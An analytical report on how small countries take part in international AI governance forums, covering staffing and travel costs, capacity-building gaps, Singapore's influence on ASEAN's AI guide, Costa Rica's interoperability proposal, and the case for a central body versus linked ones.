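A hypothetical ministry has two AI officials who each work 220 days a year. If both attend six week-long meetings a year, they use 60 of their 440 working days, or about 14 per cent, not counting the time they need to read drafts and consult people at home. At EUR 4,000 per person per trip, the travel costs EUR 48,000 a year, more than twice GPAI's annual fee.

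Leading a forum takes far more work. Estonia's co-chair thanked three members of his team by name for 249 days of work on the Geneva meeting. If all three worked on nothing else, that is about two years of one person's time. El Salvador's co-chair said that both countries' missions were quite small. In 2027 South Korea will share the chair with Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has about 50,000 people.

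Expertise is the hardest requirement to meet. Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute reminded delegates in Geneva that, according to the UN's scientific panel, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the skills to assess the most capable models. Officials who cannot tell a good test from a bad one have little to contribute to meetings on testing, even if they attend every one.

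### What it gets in return

Many of these governments want training more than any other benefit of taking part. In Geneva, Namibia's minister asked for money for digital infrastructure, programmes to build skills, and help turning global principles into national law. She hoped to see more trained regulators and a flexible template for legislation by May 2027.

The UN's projects do not match this demand very well. Its agencies run 623 projects to build AI capacity, but tools (508) and research products (498) are far more common than training and reporting on outcomes (152 combined). Senegal is helping to change this by co-facilitating a new UN network that links training and research centres. Within months, the centres had agreed on a framework for sharing skills, computing power and data. The network is not yet operational, so nobody knows how many regulators it will train.

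Countries without leading AI developers can get access to technology through different initiatives. Pax Silica plans to test a system for tracking shipments of chips and minerals with Panama's ports and customs, and expects to fund three projects at between $1 million and $50 million each. Current AI, the foundation that began at the 2025 Paris summit, told delegates that it had assembled a public chatbot from a Swiss model, Finnish computing power and Indian data. Countries can take part in such projects without a frontier developer of their own, but taking part doesn't give them any control over one.

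Brazil has tried to keep its options open by signing the WAICO agreement while remaining in GPAI. A country courted by several groups can ask each for better terms, and Brazil's large market makes the threat to go elsewhere believable. A smaller country could not copy this strategy so easily. It is hard to point to anything Brazil has gained from belonging to a forum. According to Chatham House, Brazil supports 100 joint research projects with partners in Latin America and Africa, but it does so under its own national AI plan.

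Small countries can gain some of the same influence by acting together. The African Union has been a member of the G20 since 2023, so its states will be represented jointly when the G20 considers Britain's proposed Manchester Compact. Kenya was also able to add African fraud tasks to a joint test through the Network, though other institutes ran the models.

### Two proposals and what became of them

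A government with a seat can make proposals, and it has influence when a proposal changes the final text. This can be checked by tracing the proposal through to that text.

In January 2019 Singapore published a Model AI Governance Framework for companies. Its four parts covered who is responsible for AI inside an organisation, how far people should be involved in a system's decisions, how to manage data and models, and how to communicate with those affected. Singapore then led the drafting of a regional guide for ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which the region's digital ministers endorsed in February 2024, has the same four parts.

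Singapore succeeded because it brought a finished text, had specialists who could explain it, and was working in a group of ten countries. The guide was also easy for the others to accept because it is voluntary and mostly concerns businesses that use AI in ordinary commerce, so no frontier developer had to test or delay a model. Singapore's example shows that a country without a leading developer can shape an international text, at least when the text requires little of those who adopt it.

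In Geneva, Costa Rica proposed "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House suggests that this could consist of shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documents, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages. None of the co-chairs' four areas of convergence includes the deadline or the five components. The fourth refers to "inclusive and interoperable approaches", but those exact words were already in the title of a plenary session on the programme, so they are poor evidence that Costa Rica changed anything.

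The proposal may still succeed at the UN, and it deserves to. Most of it resembles the format game, so no country would have to give up an advantage.

### One central body or many linked ones

Supporters of a central body can point to the burdens described above, since a ministry with two officials can follow one organisation but not ten. A single body would also make it harder for powerful countries to choose the forums that suit them, as the United States did with the Paris and New Delhi statements.

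A common format for incident reports also reduces the number of translations needed when many countries take part. Ten countries with different formats need 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 translations if each pair agrees on its own, but only ten if they all translate into one common format. With 50 countries, the figures are 1,225 and 50.

A common format does not require a central authority. Putting everything in one organisation does not guarantee coordination either, as only 87 of the UN's 623 capacity-building projects (14 per cent) involve more than one of its agencies. One member can also block a single body more easily, as the United States did with the WTO's appeals body.

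Smaller groups can also work faster. Tallinn warned in Geneva that AI now changes every quarter while governance works on a yearly cycle. A few institutes can revise a test within months, without the agreement of governments that oppose testing altogether. But countries outside the group see the result late, as they do with a fast-tracked ISO standard.

One speaker at the Brookings meeting compared the UN's most plausible role to that of an orchestra's conductor. To do more in that role than hold conferences, the UN would have to maintain a few practical things that every country needs: a shared vocabulary, a single form for reporting incidents, and a list of contacts in each government. Costa Rica and Namibia could use all of these, and the US government could accept them without accepting global governance. Limits on frontier models, however, need the agreement of either the governments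 that host the developers or enough large markets to make the companies comply, no matter how many other countries sign.
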